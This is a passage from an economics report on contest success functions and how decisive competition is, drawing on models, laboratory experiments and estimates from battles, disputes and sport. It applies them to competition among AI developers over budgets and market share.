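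The survival condition can eliminate a rival long before its share reaches zero. Suppose the land totals 100 units and a country needs 25 to survive. If two countries start with 60 and 40 units and m = 1.5, the smaller one holds 35 after one round, 29 after two and 20 after three, so it fails in the third round. The survival condition can also limit the number of rivals when decisiveness is low. If each country needs 25 units, the land can support four equal countries but not five, whatever the value of m.

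Hirshleifer expected anarchy, when it fails, to give way to either hierarchy or what he called amorphy. In a hierarchy, someone gains enough control to impose order on the rest. In amorphy, nobody holds resources long enough to defend them. His example of amorphy is the open sea, where fish eat on the move because defending a territory would be pointless. High decisiveness favours hierarchy in the land example because the stronger side eventually holds almost everything. Hirshleifer did not apply his model to AI, but an industry could come closer to amorphy if every new method spread too quickly for any company to earn a return on it.

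Hausken concluded instead that fighting and production can coexist even when decisiveness is well above 1, although the balance becomes easier to upset. His model treats each side as a group whose members decide for themselves how much to contribute. Each member bears the full burden of its own fighting but shares the gains with the group, so it contributes less than would be best for the group. Fewer groups can still survive as decisiveness rises. A company can pay and direct its staff, so it probably resembles Hirshleifer's single decision-maker more closely than Hausken's loose group.

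### When poorer rivals fight harder

In the land example, both countries devote the same proportion of their resources to fighting. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contestants usually have reason to devote a larger proportion and often gain ground as a result. In Hirshleifer's model, whose equations Heley (2022) restates in *The Paradox of Power*, each side divides its resources between production and fighting, all production goes into a common pool, and the ratio form divides the pool according to the two sides' fighting efforts.

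In the simplest case, the pool is the sum of what the two sides produce. Suppose A has 70 units of resources, B has 30 and m is 1. In equilibrium, each puts 25 units into fighting, which is 36 percent of A's resources and 83 percent of B's. A produces 45 and B produces 5. Each takes half the combined income of 50, even though A started with 2.3 times B's resources.

This happens because both sides gain the same amount from a slightly larger share of the pool and give up the same amount when they move a unit of resources from production to fighting. They therefore put equal effort into fighting, as long as the poorer side has enough resources to do so, which is the case when the richer side has at most (2 + m)/m times as much as the poorer side. That limit is 3 to 1 at m = 1, 2 to 1 at m = 2 and 1.5 to 1 at m = 4.

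Beyond the limit, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still puts in less than the richer side, but its share may grow. If A starts with 80 units and B with 20 at m = 1, A puts 25 units into fighting and B puts in all 20. A then takes 55 percent of the income, far less than the 80 percent of resources it started with.

Hirshleifer concluded that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only when decisiveness (m) is high enough. In this simple case, the threshold depends on how unequal the sides are. A side with four times its rival's resources increases its lead if m is above about 3.2, while a side with twice its rival's resources needs m above about 4.3. At m = 4, a lead of 1.5 to 1 disappears, but a lead of 4 to 1 grows to 5.5 to 1. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) later tested the model in laboratory experiments.

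These values are much higher than the threshold of 1 in the reinvestment example because the poorer side can respond by fighting harder. It can do so only if it has resources to divert from other uses. A start-up that already spends all its revenue on model development has none, although a richer rival may still choose to spend less than it could. The common pool also makes catching up unusually easy, since the poorer side can take income that the richer side produced. An AI developer can win customers from a rival, but it has no direct claim on the rival's other profits.

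### Why equality can fail as the number of rivals grows

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models how power accumulates when many players compete repeatedly. Power could mean weapons, organizational capacity or political influence. Players inherit a stock of power that wears out unless they maintain it, and every period they compete for a fixed amount of resources. Their chances of winning follow the difference form, with contest sensitivity k (λ in the paper).

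Each further unit of investment within a period costs more than the last, so building power quickly is expensive. A player keeps investing until the gain from another unit equals its cost. With a prize of 1, the gain is

kp(1 − p)

where p is the player's current chance of winning. As in Hirshleifer's example of peace, this is largest between two equal rivals. Competition between near equals therefore pushes both to build more power, though neither gets ahead. Economists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in the same place.

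Players who are far behind gain little from another unit because they would still probably lose, so they stop investing and their power declines. This discouragement effect also applies to a leader who is far ahead, because they already win nearly every time. With only two players, p(1 − p) is the same for both, so a gap between them weakens both incentives equally.

A third player changes this. Suppose k is 4 and the players hold 1, 0.5 and 0.5 units of power. The leader wins 79 percent of the time and each follower wins 11 percent. The marginal value of a unit of power is about 0.67 for the leader but only 0.38 for each follower, so the leader invests faster even if everyone faces the same costs. If two players start close together and ahead of the third, they push each other to gain more power while the third falls further behind.

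Papazyan proves that only a few arrangements can last: all players hold the maximum amount of power, none holds any, one holds power alone, or several hold the maximum while the others have none. Which arrangement the players reach depends on where they begin, and small disturbances don't move them from one to another.

Equality at full power lasts only if each player gains more from its last unit of power than it pays to maintain it. With N equal players, each has a 1/N chance of winning, so the condition is

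k(N − 1)/N² > marginal cost of upkeep

At k = 4, the gain is 1 with two players, 0.64 with five and 0.36 with ten. One of Papazyan's simulations uses an upkeep cost of 0.3 at maximum power, so equality can last with 12 players but not with 13. This limit comes from illustrative costs, so it doesn't estimate how many AI developers could compete as equals. More generally, as the number of strong rivals rises, each faces more combined competition and gains less from maintaining its power, until some stop maintaining it.

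Higher contest sensitivity has opposite effects depending on how equal the players are. Among equals, it raises the reward for keeping up, so equality can survive with more players. If k were 8 in the same example, the limit would rise from 12 players to 25. Once players are clearly unequal, higher sensitivity makes power concentrate faster. Predicting concentration would therefore require knowing how far apart the rivals already are, as well as the value of k.

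Papazyan built on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's 2023 model of a contest between the state and civil society. In the model, balanced competition strengthens both sides, while a large imbalance lets one dominate. They call the set of starting points that lead to balance the "narrow corridor". Players who already have more power can also add to it more easily. This advantage is important when there are only two players, because the difference form gives the leader and the laggard the same gain from another unit of power.

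The two models also differ on how strong a dictator becomes. Acemoglu and Robinson found that a dictator ends up with less power than it would have in balanced competition, because nobody pushes it to build more. Papazyan found that a dictator holds more power as the number of powerless players increases. Under the difference form, each powerless player has a small chance of winning, and together these chances are large enough to keep the dictator investing.

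In Papazyan's model, players consume the resources they win instead of reinvesting them, and only their stock of power passes to the next period. Power therefore concentrates because of players' incentives, not because winners have more money. Papazyan notes that unequal outcomes become more likely if winning a conflict also adds to the winner's power. Patience makes them less likely. The main results assume that players care little about the future, but if players are extremely patient, the only lasting arrangement is for everyone to hold maximum power.

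### Contests decided over several battles

Discouragement can also arise when contestants must win several battles to get one prize. Suppose two equal developers compete for a $10 billion contract that goes to the first to win two technical trials. Each trial follows the ratio form with m = 1, and both know the earlier results when they choose their budgets.

If A and B each win one of the first two trials, the last is worth the full $10 billion. Each then spends $2.5 billion on it and can expect a profit of $2.5 billion from that point. Suppose instead that A has won the first trial and the second is about to begin. Winning it would give A the contract, while losing it would leave A with an expected $2.5 billion, so A has $7.5 billion at stake. B would get nothing by losing and an expected $2.5 billion by winning, so B has $2.5 billion at stake. A therefore spends $1.4 billion on the second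 trial, B spends $0.5 billion, and A wins it 75 percent of the time.

The developers are equally capable, so luck decides the first trial, but its winner also wins the contract 88 percent of the time. If both developers kept making equal efforts after that trial, the figure would be 75 percent. The other 13 percentage points come from the effect of the first result on their spending.

The decisiveness of each battle affects how long the laggard persists. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan, 2020) studies a contest that ends when one player has won a set number of battles more than the other. With the ratio form at m = 1 and rising costs of effort, both players keep fighting until the end. The leader makes more effort than the laggard, and their combined effort falls as either approaches victory. The laggard still wins some battles and can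 retake the lead.

They contrast this with a 2005 model by Kai Konrad and Dan Kovenock in which each battle is an all-pay auction, where luck plays no part. Between equal players, all the effort then comes in the first battle, because the loser gives up and the winner takes the remaining battles without further effort. Discouragement is therefore complete in this model, but only partial when luck has a large influence.

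A contest can still become lopsided after many noisy battles. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests as the margin needed for victory becomes very large. A large enough lead discourages the laggard almost completely, even if the leader is still far from winning, and the leader's chance of winning each further battle approaches 100 percent. Total spending stays below the value of the prize, and the gap doesn't disappear however long the contest becomes.

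They trace this to rules under which only the number of wins matters. An early victory counts as much as a recent one, so an advantage can build up without limit. But if a player must win several battles in a row, one defeat erases its progress. The rivals keep spending because the leader can easily lose its lead, and in very long contests they spend almost the whole value of the prize. Deng and colleagues find the same result when a contest can return to its starting point at random, and in a model of repeated challenges to an incumbent that they apply to emerging technologies.

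Standards battles between firms seem closer to the case in which advantages build up. Deng and colleagues give the example of Sony and JVC, which competed over home video formats and needed component technologies, suppliers and makers of complementary goods. Each new partner made the format more useful and remained valuable later. But if a new technical approach makes earlier AI models obsolete, a past winner keeps little advantage beyond the money and staff it gained.

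Rewards along the way also reduce discouragement. If the winner of each trial in the $10 billion example also gets $2 billion immediately, a developer that loses the first trial has $5 billion at stake in the second, while the leader has $9 billion at stake. The leader's chance of winning the second trial falls from 75 to 64 percent. AI developers sell their models while they work on the next ones, so a laggard usually has some reason to keep competing even if it has little hope of eventual dominance.

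### From power struggles to companies

Several assumptions behind these models fit companies reasonably well. A developer's capacity carries over from one round to the next, but it declines as chips age, employees leave and AI models become outdated. Costs rise more steeply when a company expands quickly, since it must bid for scarce chips or hire people who already have good jobs. Companies also watch one another's results before deciding how much to invest.

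The assumption that no new developer enters is harder to accept. In the reinvestment example with m = 1.5, A eventually has more than a hundred times B's budget, but this doesn't protect it from a new developer with rich backers. If the entrant can raise half of A's budget, it wins 26 percent of the revenue they compete for, however weak B has become. A's dominance lasts only if its reinvested earnings exceed what outsiders are willing to put behind a challenger, or if money alone can't buy what A has. Papazyan's model also fixes the number of players, so a newcomer can't replace one who has fallen behind.

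Capital markets matter for established rivals too. Hirshleifer's contestants and the developers in the simplest reinvestment example have only the resources they already hold. Real companies can borrow or sell shares against future profits, so a bad round need not reduce the next budget. Current effort then doesn't have to depend on current revenue, which makes the threshold of m = 1 unreliable as a prediction for any particular market. But investors may also respond to a bad round by moving their money to the leader.

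A fixed prize is also unrealistic when the market is growing. If revenue doubles for everyone, the ratio of budgets follows the same path as before, so growth by itself does not stop a lead from widening. But it can keep a smaller company above the minimum it needs to survive. If a frontier model costs $10 billion and the market is worth $40 billion, a company needs a quarter of the revenue to pay for one. If the market grows to $100 billion, a tenth is enough. Growth doesn't help the smaller company if the cost of a competitive model rises just as fast.

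Companies also operate under laws, unlike the contestants in Hirshleifer's anarchy. They can sign contracts, merge and license technology, and governments can block mergers or force a dominant company to deal with rivals. These deals and interventions could raise or lower concentration even if decisiveness stayed the same.

This makes it difficult to infer m from a widening lead. Suppose A begins with 1.5 times B's budget and has a lasting advantage that doubles its odds. Even at m = 0.8, its lead grows to 2.8, 4.5 and 6.7 to 1 over the next three rounds. Without that advantage but with m = 1.5, the lead grows to 1.8, 2.5 and 3.9 to 1. The less decisive contest produces the larger gap at first, but its lead grows by a shrinking percentage each round, while the percentage rises in the more decisive contest. An observer would need several rounds of data, and fairly stable conditions, to distinguish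 between them.

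## Laboratory experiments that vary decisiveness

In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the contest success function and can change m while keeping everything else the same. Participants typically receive some money, decide how much of it to spend on winning a prize, and keep whatever they have at the end. Economists can then compare what people spend with the Nash equilibrium for that value of m.

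### Unequal players who can produce or fight

Durham and colleagues tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the prediction that a poorer side gains on a richer one unless decisiveness is high. In 24 experiments, 279 people divided their resources between producing income and fighting over it. Some kept the same partner, while others got a new one every round.

The researchers compared the players' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with a cooperative outcome, in which both players fight less and so have a larger total income to divide. The choices were much closer to the equilibrium, and the results supported the paradox of power.

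But players also departed slightly from the equilibrium towards cooperation. They did so more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, and more in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole. When one player departed from the equilibrium, the other tended to depart in the same direction. Durham and colleagues thought players were learning to cooperate.

Cooperation of this kind does not necessarily stop the poorer side from catching up. Suppose again that A has 70 units of resources, B has 30 and m is 1. In equilibrium, each puts 25 units into fighting and gets an income of 25. If both cut their fighting to 15, they still divide the income equally, but each now gets 35. A would keep its original lead only if B also agreed to take a smaller share.

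Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a stronger effect of repeated contact in a similar game. Players who met repeatedly put considerably less into fighting, because some groups avoided it altogether. Many of these groups fought heavily at first, and players had to take costly steps to signal that they wanted peace.

People may also prepare for a contest and then avoid it. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) let players choose between production and protection before they bargained. If bargaining failed, one player won everything in a contest. Across different endowments and contest success functions, most players invested more in preparing for the contest than theory predicted, yet many compromised even when the contest would have paid them more. If companies behaved this way, heavy spending could end in a merger or a licensing deal instead of one company's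 victory.

### When one win helps with the next

The reinvestment models predict that leads grow when winners can use their gains in later rounds. *Ruling the Roost* (2024) reports an experiment in which groups of six players competed repeatedly for prizes called chickens. Winning made later wins more likely in the version that included patronage, and slightly harder in the other version.

With patronage, the top player in each group won almost half the chickens on average, and the bottom player won 2 percent. Without patronage, the top player won 20 percent and the bottom player 13 percent, close to an equal split of 17 percent each. Patronage changes what a win is worth later but leaves m the same, so a win's later value can by itself make the split much more unequal.

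Even with patronage, inequality was less extreme and early winners kept their advantage less reliably than the theory predicted. The models may therefore overestimate how completely a leader takes over, at least when people make the decisions and the contest lasts only a laboratory session.

### How spending changes with decisiveness

Most experiments on decisiveness use a simpler contest in which players can only spend money or keep it. In 1989, Millner and Pratt compared m = 1 with m = 3 in two-person contests for an $8 prize. The average player spent $2.24 at m = 1, where the equilibrium is $2, and $3.34 at m = 3.

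Millner and Pratt expected each player to spend $6 at m = 3, because they used the formula for equal rivals with fixed budgets, which fails when m is above 2. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) gives the correct equilibrium, in which players choose their budgets at random and together spend close to the full value of the prize, or about $4 each. Baye and colleagues considered the experiment consistent with their solution, although people spent about a sixth less than $4.

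Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, compared two contests that differ widely in decisiveness, a lottery with m = 1 and an all-pay auction. Each of 116 students in Amsterdam played 30 rounds of one of the contests against randomly chosen opponents. In every round, each player received 15 points and could bid any whole number of them for a prize of 13 points. A printed table showed players the average earnings for every combination of bids.

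In equilibrium, both lottery players bid 3, while auction players choose bids at random between 0 and 12, with an average of 6. Actual bids averaged 5.05 in the lottery and 5.96 in the auction. The table compares dissipation in both studies.

| Experiment | Predicted dissipation | Observed dissipation | Spending relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, m = 1 | 50% | 56% | 12% higher |
| 1989, m = 3 | About 100% | 84% | About 16% lower |
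| 1998, m = 1 | 46% | 78% | 68% higher |
| 1998, all-pay auction | 92% | 92% | 1% lower |

In both studies, people spent more when the contest was more decisive, but the increase was smaller than theory predicted. Dissipation rose by 28 percentage points in the first study, compared with a predicted rise of about 50, and by 14 points in the second, compared with a predicted 46. People overspent in the noisy contests but spent about the predicted amount or less in the decisive ones.

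Bids in the Amsterdam experiment varied widely around the averages. The most common lottery bid was 3, as predicted, but bids ranged from 1 to 15. Players in one lottery session spent more over 30 rounds than players did in three of the four auction sessions. In about a fifth of lottery rounds, the two players together spent more than the prize was worth, which should never happen in the lottery's equilibrium. In the auction, they did so in 38 percent of rounds, close to the predicted 39 percent.

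The lottery players improved with practice. In the last ten rounds their average bid was 4.50, which was still 50 percent too high. Auction players averaged 5.87 in those rounds, so the difference between the two contests became clearer.

Decisive contests don't always eliminate overspending. Davis and Reilly (1998) ran lotteries and all-pay auctions with four players instead of two. Potters and colleagues report that people spent more in the auctions but persistently overspent in both. They criticize the design because players had limited cash, which changes the equilibrium, and because an auction with more than two players can have several equilibria. They also note that Davis and Reilly ran few sessions and combined them with other treatments, so the order could have affected the results.

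Sheremeta (2013) also concludes that people overspend significantly in all-pay auctions. But average effort is close to what theory predicts in rank-order tournaments, where the best performance wins and performance usually depends on effort plus luck. A general tendency to compete too hard would not easily explain both results.

### Why people overspend

One possible cause is that people enjoy winning and so value it at more than the cash prize. With m = 1, each of two equal players should spend a quarter of what winning is worth to them. An average bid of 5.05 would mean that the Amsterdam players valued a win at about 20 points, or 7 more than the prize. People with the same tastes should have bid about 10 on average in the all-pay auction, but the average bid there was 6. Enjoyment therefore can't be the whole explanation unless people enjoy winning a lottery much more than winning an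 auction.

Potters and colleagues emphasized mistakes and confusion. Mistakes can raise average spending even if people are no more likely to bid too much than too little, because the lottery's equilibrium bid is near the bottom of the allowed range. If 46 percent of lottery bids were random numbers from 0 to 15 and the rest were 3, the average would be about 5.1, close to what people bid. The same proportion of random bids in the auction would raise the average only from 6 to about 6.7, because the equilibrium average is already near the middle of the range.

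Random mistakes could also explain overspending with four players. In an all-pay auction among four equal players who all take part, each spends a quarter of the prize on average, compared with half when there are two, so mistakes would again push the average up.

If people overspend because they can't work out the odds, they should spend less when given a table of payoffs. *Reexamining Efficient Rent-Seeking in Laboratory Markets* (Shogren and Baik, 1991) reports that players with such a table spent the equilibrium amount at m = 1. But the experiment had only ten pairs of players, and each pair played together repeatedly, so some players may have spent less because they were cooperating. The players in the Amsterdam experiment also had a table, and they still overspent when their opponents kept changing.

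In a 1991 follow-up, Millner and Pratt argued that risk aversion could also explain the gap between their results and the equilibrium at m = 1. Theory usually assumes that players care only about average earnings, but real players may also dislike the chance of a loss.

### What overspending would mean for companies

Each cause of overspending would have different consequences in a company. If mistakes are responsible, a board can help by questioning a budget before the company commits to it. But the best budget depends on what rivals will spend, and a board has no table of payoffs to consult. Practice may not help quickly either. The Amsterdam players still overspent after 20 rounds, and an AI developer trains far fewer than 20 generations of frontier models. Davis and Reilly also found no significant difference between experienced and inexperienced players.

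The size of the prize may also affect overspending. The prize was worth about 40 US cents per round in Amsterdam and $8 in Millner and Pratt's experiment, where players overspent much less at m = 1. This is only weak evidence that people are more careful with larger sums, because the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Millner and Pratt let players add to their spending during a round instead of having them choose once, simultaneously.

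If leaders enjoy winning, their investors earn less. Suppose A and B compete for $10 billion with m = 1, and A's chief executive values a win at $15.5 billion, about the premium that the lottery bids would imply. A spends $3.7 billion, B spends $2.4 billion, and A wins 61 percent of the time. A's investors make $2.4 billion on average, compared with $2.5 billion if the chief executive cared only about profit. B's investors make only $1.5 billion on average.

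A's investors therefore have little reason to restrain their chief executive. B loses much more, because it faces a stronger opponent and wins less often. A founder who controls most of the votes could keep overspending even if investors objected.

If A and B overspend by the same proportion, their chances under the ratio form stay the same. Their profits fall, which may discourage other companies from entering or push a weaker one below the minimum it needs to survive. The extra spending may still be useful, because Sheremeta notes that research can benefit people outside the company that pays for it, so society may benefit from more research than the companies would choose to do.

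Companies may also show more restraint than laboratory players because they watch each other for years. In *Efficient rent-seeking in experiment*, Vogt, Weimann and Yang (2002) found that people in open-ended contests learned to reach the efficient outcome, in which they waste little on competing. This held for different group sizes and intensities of competition. They suggest this result could explain why spending on political favours is much lower than standard models predict. AI developers might hold back if each expected the others to respond to an increase in its own budget, though this becomes harder when they can't see their rivals' spending.

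### Why spending doesn't reveal decisiveness

These experiments show how people respond to a given m, but they provide no estimate of m for any market or war, because the experimenter chose its value. A finding that people overspend at m = 1 is not evidence that m = 1 is right for AI developers.

The results also make it risky to infer m from how much companies spend. In theory, two equal rivals in an interior equilibrium together spend a share m/2 of the prize, so an observer could estimate m by doubling that share. For Millner and Pratt's players, this would give 1.1 when the true value was 1, and 1.7 when it was 3. It would give about 1.6 for the Amsterdam lottery, where m was 1, and about 1.8 for the auction, which was perfectly decisive. To estimate m, the observer would need to know how often the side that spent more won.

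## Estimates of decisiveness from war, sport and other real contests

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to infer m from records of who won and how much effort each side made. In the ratio form, the logarithm of the odds of winning rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the effort ratio:

log(odds that A beats B) = c + m × log(A's effort / B's effort)

The slope is decisiveness, and the constant c measures any advantage A has when efforts are equal. Researchers estimate both with a logistic regression, which finds the values that make the recorded wins and losses most likely. To estimate k in the difference form, they replace the log ratio with the difference between the efforts.

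In an invented example, companies A and B pitch against each other for 200 contracts. They spend equal amounts on 100 of the pitches, and A wins 60, or odds of 1.5 to 1. On the other 100, A spends twice as much as B and wins 75, or odds of 3 to 1. Doubling A's relative spending doubled its odds, so m is 1. An analyst who saw only the second 100 pitches and assumed the companies were otherwise equal would estimate m at about 1.6.

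Even with 200 contests, the 95 percent confidence interval for m in this example runs from about 0.1 to 1.9. More contests or a wider range of spending ratios would narrow it.

Jia and colleagues found few studies that estimate decisiveness from real contests, compared with a large body of theory. Effort is hard to observe, and the available data rarely match the models' assumptions.

### Battles

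Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, estimated m from 315 battles in European wars of the seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. More than half took place in the Thirty Years' War or the War of the Spanish Succession. Hwang measured effort by the number of soldiers on each side and controlled for differences between national armies and between wars. The estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.12 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.9. At 0.70, an army twice the size of its enemy wins 62 percent of the time if the two are otherwise equal.

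The records list a winner and a loser for each battle, but the regression requires a "side A" chosen independently of the result, so Hwang picked one at random. When he instead entered every battle twice, once from each side, and corrected for the duplication, he estimated m at 0.80, with an interval that just included 1.

Hwang's estimate of m for the Second World War is much higher, at 3.42 with a standard error of 0.68. At that value, a side with twice its enemy's strength would win 91 percent of the time. But effort is measured differently here, so the higher estimate doesn't show that numbers had become more decisive. The data come from the military historian Trevor Dupuy and give only the ratio of the two sides' "combat power", an index that combines troops with their weapons and the circumstances in which they fought. A headcount leaves out tanks, air support and terrain, so their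 effects look like luck, and m comes out lower than it would if the same battles were measured with an index that includes them.

The wartime estimate is probably also less precise than it appears. The largest ratio in the data is 7.54, the smallest is exactly its inverse and the median is 1, which suggests that each battle appears twice, once from each side. If Hwang's standard error doesn't account for this, the correct error should be closer to 0.96, and the interval would run from about 1.5 to 5.3.

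Much can depend on things other than the force ratio. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical combat data, has figures for American attacks on the German army in Italy in 1943 and 1944. The Americans won 42 percent of the 26 engagements in which they had 1.22 to 1.49 times the German forces, and 43 percent of the 30 in which they had 1.50 to 1.95 times. The attackers lost more often than they won despite having more forces, so the defenders must have had some other advantage, which belongs in the constant c.

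The two win rates also provide weak evidence about m. From the middle of one range to the middle of the other, the win rate would rise by about 20 percentage points if m were 3.42 and by about 4 if m were 0.70. It actually rose by 1 point. With so few engagements, the standard error of that difference is 13 points, so the figures fit the lower value better but can't exclude the higher one.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and concluded that numerical superiority stayed crucial throughout, despite changes in weapons. Jia and Skaperdas (2011) reproduce their figures in *Technologies of Conflict*. Raising the force ratio by one, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, increased the attacker's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. An advantage in leadership increased it by 45 points, in morale by 27 and in intelligence by 26, while technology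 had no detectable effect.

The effect of numbers is statistically clear but small compared with that of leadership. Rotte and Schmidt used the force ratio instead of its logarithm, so their coefficient doesn't directly estimate m. Near their average ratio of 2.2 to 1, it corresponds to an m of roughly 0.45 if attackers at that ratio won about half the time.

### Disputes and wars between countries

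National resources predict who wins a dispute much less reliably than the number of soldiers predicts who wins a battle. Political scientists often measure those resources with the Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a country's shares of world population, industry and military strength. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the ratio of two sides' capabilities predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing.

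If the capability ratio measured effort well, this would mean that m is close to zero. But Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to build another measure from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better, so the standard ratio had lost useful information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also warns that power has too many dimensions for any such index to measure easily.

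The index also does not measure how hard a country tries. A large country that sends a small part of its army to a distant dispute gets the same score as it would if it were fighting for survival. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* estimates a model in which a coalition's strength depends on its members' effort as well as their resources. Members may rely on their partners' effort, so a coalition can be weaker than its combined resources would suggest.

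Other advantages vary with the type of conflict. *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) reports that moving first brings little advantage in wars between states but a substantial one in lower-level disputes. A constant c estimated from pooled data would be wrong for both.

These estimates don't establish that single battles are more decisive than whole wars, because they measure different things. The battle studies count the forces that fought, while the capability index includes steel production and people who never went near the front. Many disputes also end without a war. A fair comparison would need the same measure of effort for battles and wars. There is also a theoretical reason to expect wars to be more decisive, because a majority of several noisy contests is more decisive than any one of them. If a war went to the side that won most of seven independent battles,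 each with m = 0.70, an army twice as large as its enemy would win the war 75 percent of the time, as if m were about 1.6.

### Basketball and baseball

Sport has many more contests than war, with clear results and stable rules. In *An Empirical Study of Contest Success Functions*, Jia (2006) uses 29,066 NBA games from the 1991–92 to 2003–04 seasons. He measures a team's effort by the pay of its players on court, calculated as each player's salary per minute multiplied by the minutes he played. He estimates the decisiveness parameter m at 1.27, with a standard error of about 0.03. At that value, a team with twice its opponent's pay on court wins 71 percent of the time if the teams are otherwise equal.

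Teams with equal pay often did not have equal odds of winning. At equal pay, the Utah Jazz had 2.2 times the odds of the Atlanta Hawks against the same opponent, while the Memphis Grizzlies had only 0.6 times Atlanta's odds. At m = 1.27, Atlanta would have needed 85 percent more pay on court than Utah to have an even chance against it. Teams therefore differed widely in how well they used their money, even with a moderate m.

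Pay is an imperfect measure of effort because long contracts fix it years in advance and league rules limit it. Jia found that players' statistics explained about 46 percent of the variation in salaries, and that only points scored had a clear positive effect. He argued that pay still reflects how seriously a team takes a game, because a team that wants to win keeps its best players on court.

Baseball has a well-known formula that looks like an estimate of m. The baseball writer Bill James proposed that a team's share of wins over a season is roughly

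runs scored² / (runs scored² + runs allowed²)

Later analysts found that an exponent of about 1.83 fits better. But runs are a result of effort and luck rather than a measure of effort. The team with more runs always wins the game, so the exponent describes how runs are spread across a season's games.

Basketball analysts use the same formula with points and an exponent of about 14. A team that scores 5 percent more points than it allows therefore wins about two-thirds of its games. This exponent is compatible with Jia's exponent of 1.27 for pay if doubling a team's relative pay raises its relative score by 6 or 7 percent.

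### Advertising, elections, lobbying and research

Economists modelled advertising with the ratio form as early as 1958, but a model that assumes a value of m is not evidence for that value. Empirical results in these fields often need converting to be comparable with the figures above.

Studies of advertising often report an elasticity, the percentage change in sales from 1 percent more advertising. In the ratio form, 1 percent more effort raises a contestant's share by m(1 − p) percent, where p is its current share. For example, if 1 percent more advertising raises a hypothetical brand's market share by 0.1 percent, from 20 to 20.02 percent, m is 0.125. This conversion works only with the elasticity of market share, because if advertising also attracts new buyers to the whole market, the elasticity of sales would overstate m.

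In elections, m depends on whether the prize is the seat, which can't be divided, or a share of the vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling a candidate's relative spending raises her expected vote from 50 to 52 percent. For vote share, m is 0.12. But if chance events move her vote share with a standard deviation of 4 points, her chance of winning the seat rises from 50 to 69 percent, which gives an m of about 1.2, ten times as high.

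Lobbying and research contests may end with no winner, as when a legislature leaves the law unchanged or no firm solves the problem. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the contest success function that adds a constant s for this outcome:

p1 = x1^m / (s + x1^m + x2^m)

The constant cancels out of the odds between A and B, so researchers could still estimate m from contests that had a winner. But they would need to know what the losers spent, and patent records list only the winner.

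### The estimates compared

The standard errors are in brackets, and the fourth column assumes that the two sides are otherwise equal.

| Contest | Measure of effort | Exponent | Chance with twice the rival's effort | Best-fitting form | Is it an estimate of m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European battles, 17th and early 18th centuries (Hwang) | Soldiers | 0.70 (0.12) | 62% | Ratio, compared with difference | Yes |
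| Second World War battles (Hwang) | Combat power index | 3.42 (0.68, perhaps 0.96) | 91% | Only ratio possible | Yes, but for the index |
| Battles, 1600–1973 (Rotte and Schmidt) | Force ratio | About 0.45 after rough conversion | 58% | Not compared | No |
| Militarized disputes (Carroll and Kenkel) | National capabilities | None | Barely better than guessing | Not compared | No |
| NBA games (Jia) | Pay of players on court | 1.27 (0.03) | 71% | Probit, in a later version | Yes |
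| Baseball seasons | Runs | 1.83 to 2 | 78% to 80% | Not compared | No, runs are a result |
| Basketball seasons | Points | About 14 | Over 99% | Not compared | No, points are a result |

### Why an estimate can be too low or too high

Standard errors account only for sampling error. The estimates can also be wrong because of how researchers measure effort and which contests they observe.

Random errors in measuring effort lower estimates of m. If a researcher overstates one side's effort, that side will seem to do badly for its effort, and effort will seem to affect victory less than it does. When errors in the log ratio of efforts vary as much as the true log ratio, the estimate is roughly half the true value. Such errors affect Hwang's headcounts and Jia's salaries, and they probably explain much of why national capabilities fail to predict disputes.

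Estimates of m are too high when unmeasured strengths tend to accompany effort. Rich teams may also have better coaches, and large armies may have better officers. A regression that leaves these out attributes their effect to money or numbers, as in the invented example where an analyst got 1.6 instead of 1. Hwang and Jia reduced the problem by including a separate constant for each army or team. This controls for lasting differences, but not for advantages that change from one battle or season to the next.

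The bias reverses when the weaker side makes more effort to compensate. Attackers bring extra troops because defenders have prepared their positions, and a politician in a safe seat has little reason to spend much on a campaign. A researcher who doesn't account for the defences or the safe seat will underestimate how much effort achieves.

Estimates of m can also be too low because some contests never take place. Suppose every outnumbered army faces an enemy twice its size. Half have excellent commanders and would win 50 percent of their battles, while the rest would win 16 percent. Together they would win a third, which gives an m of 1. If the badly led armies all retreat or surrender before fighting, the data include only the well-led ones, which win half their battles, and the estimate of m falls to zero. The same thing happens in a market if weak companies leave before anyone records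 their defeat.

Rivals can also change their effort during a contest. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side that is far behind may give up, which makes the winner's total effort look larger and raises the estimate of m. The estimate falls if a side that is far ahead eases off. They expect these changes in effort to matter less in large battles than in small ones. For basketball, Jia later removed games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also removed regular-season games after 31 March, when some teams already knew their final position.

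The historians who rated commanders and morale knew who had won, so they may have rated the winners too highly. Jia and Skaperdas cite work by Dan Reiter and Allan Stam suggesting that this bias is not severe, because few of the ratings correlate strongly with victory. Even so, the 45-point effect of leadership deserves more caution than the effect of troop numbers, which historians can count.

An instrumental variable, which changes a contestant's effort but has no other effect on the result, can remedy several of these problems. Researchers have used rainfall this way in studies of civil conflict, because drought damages a farming economy. For AI developers, a fire at a chip supplier might serve if it reduced one company's computing power without affecting its rivals.

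### Contests with more than two sides

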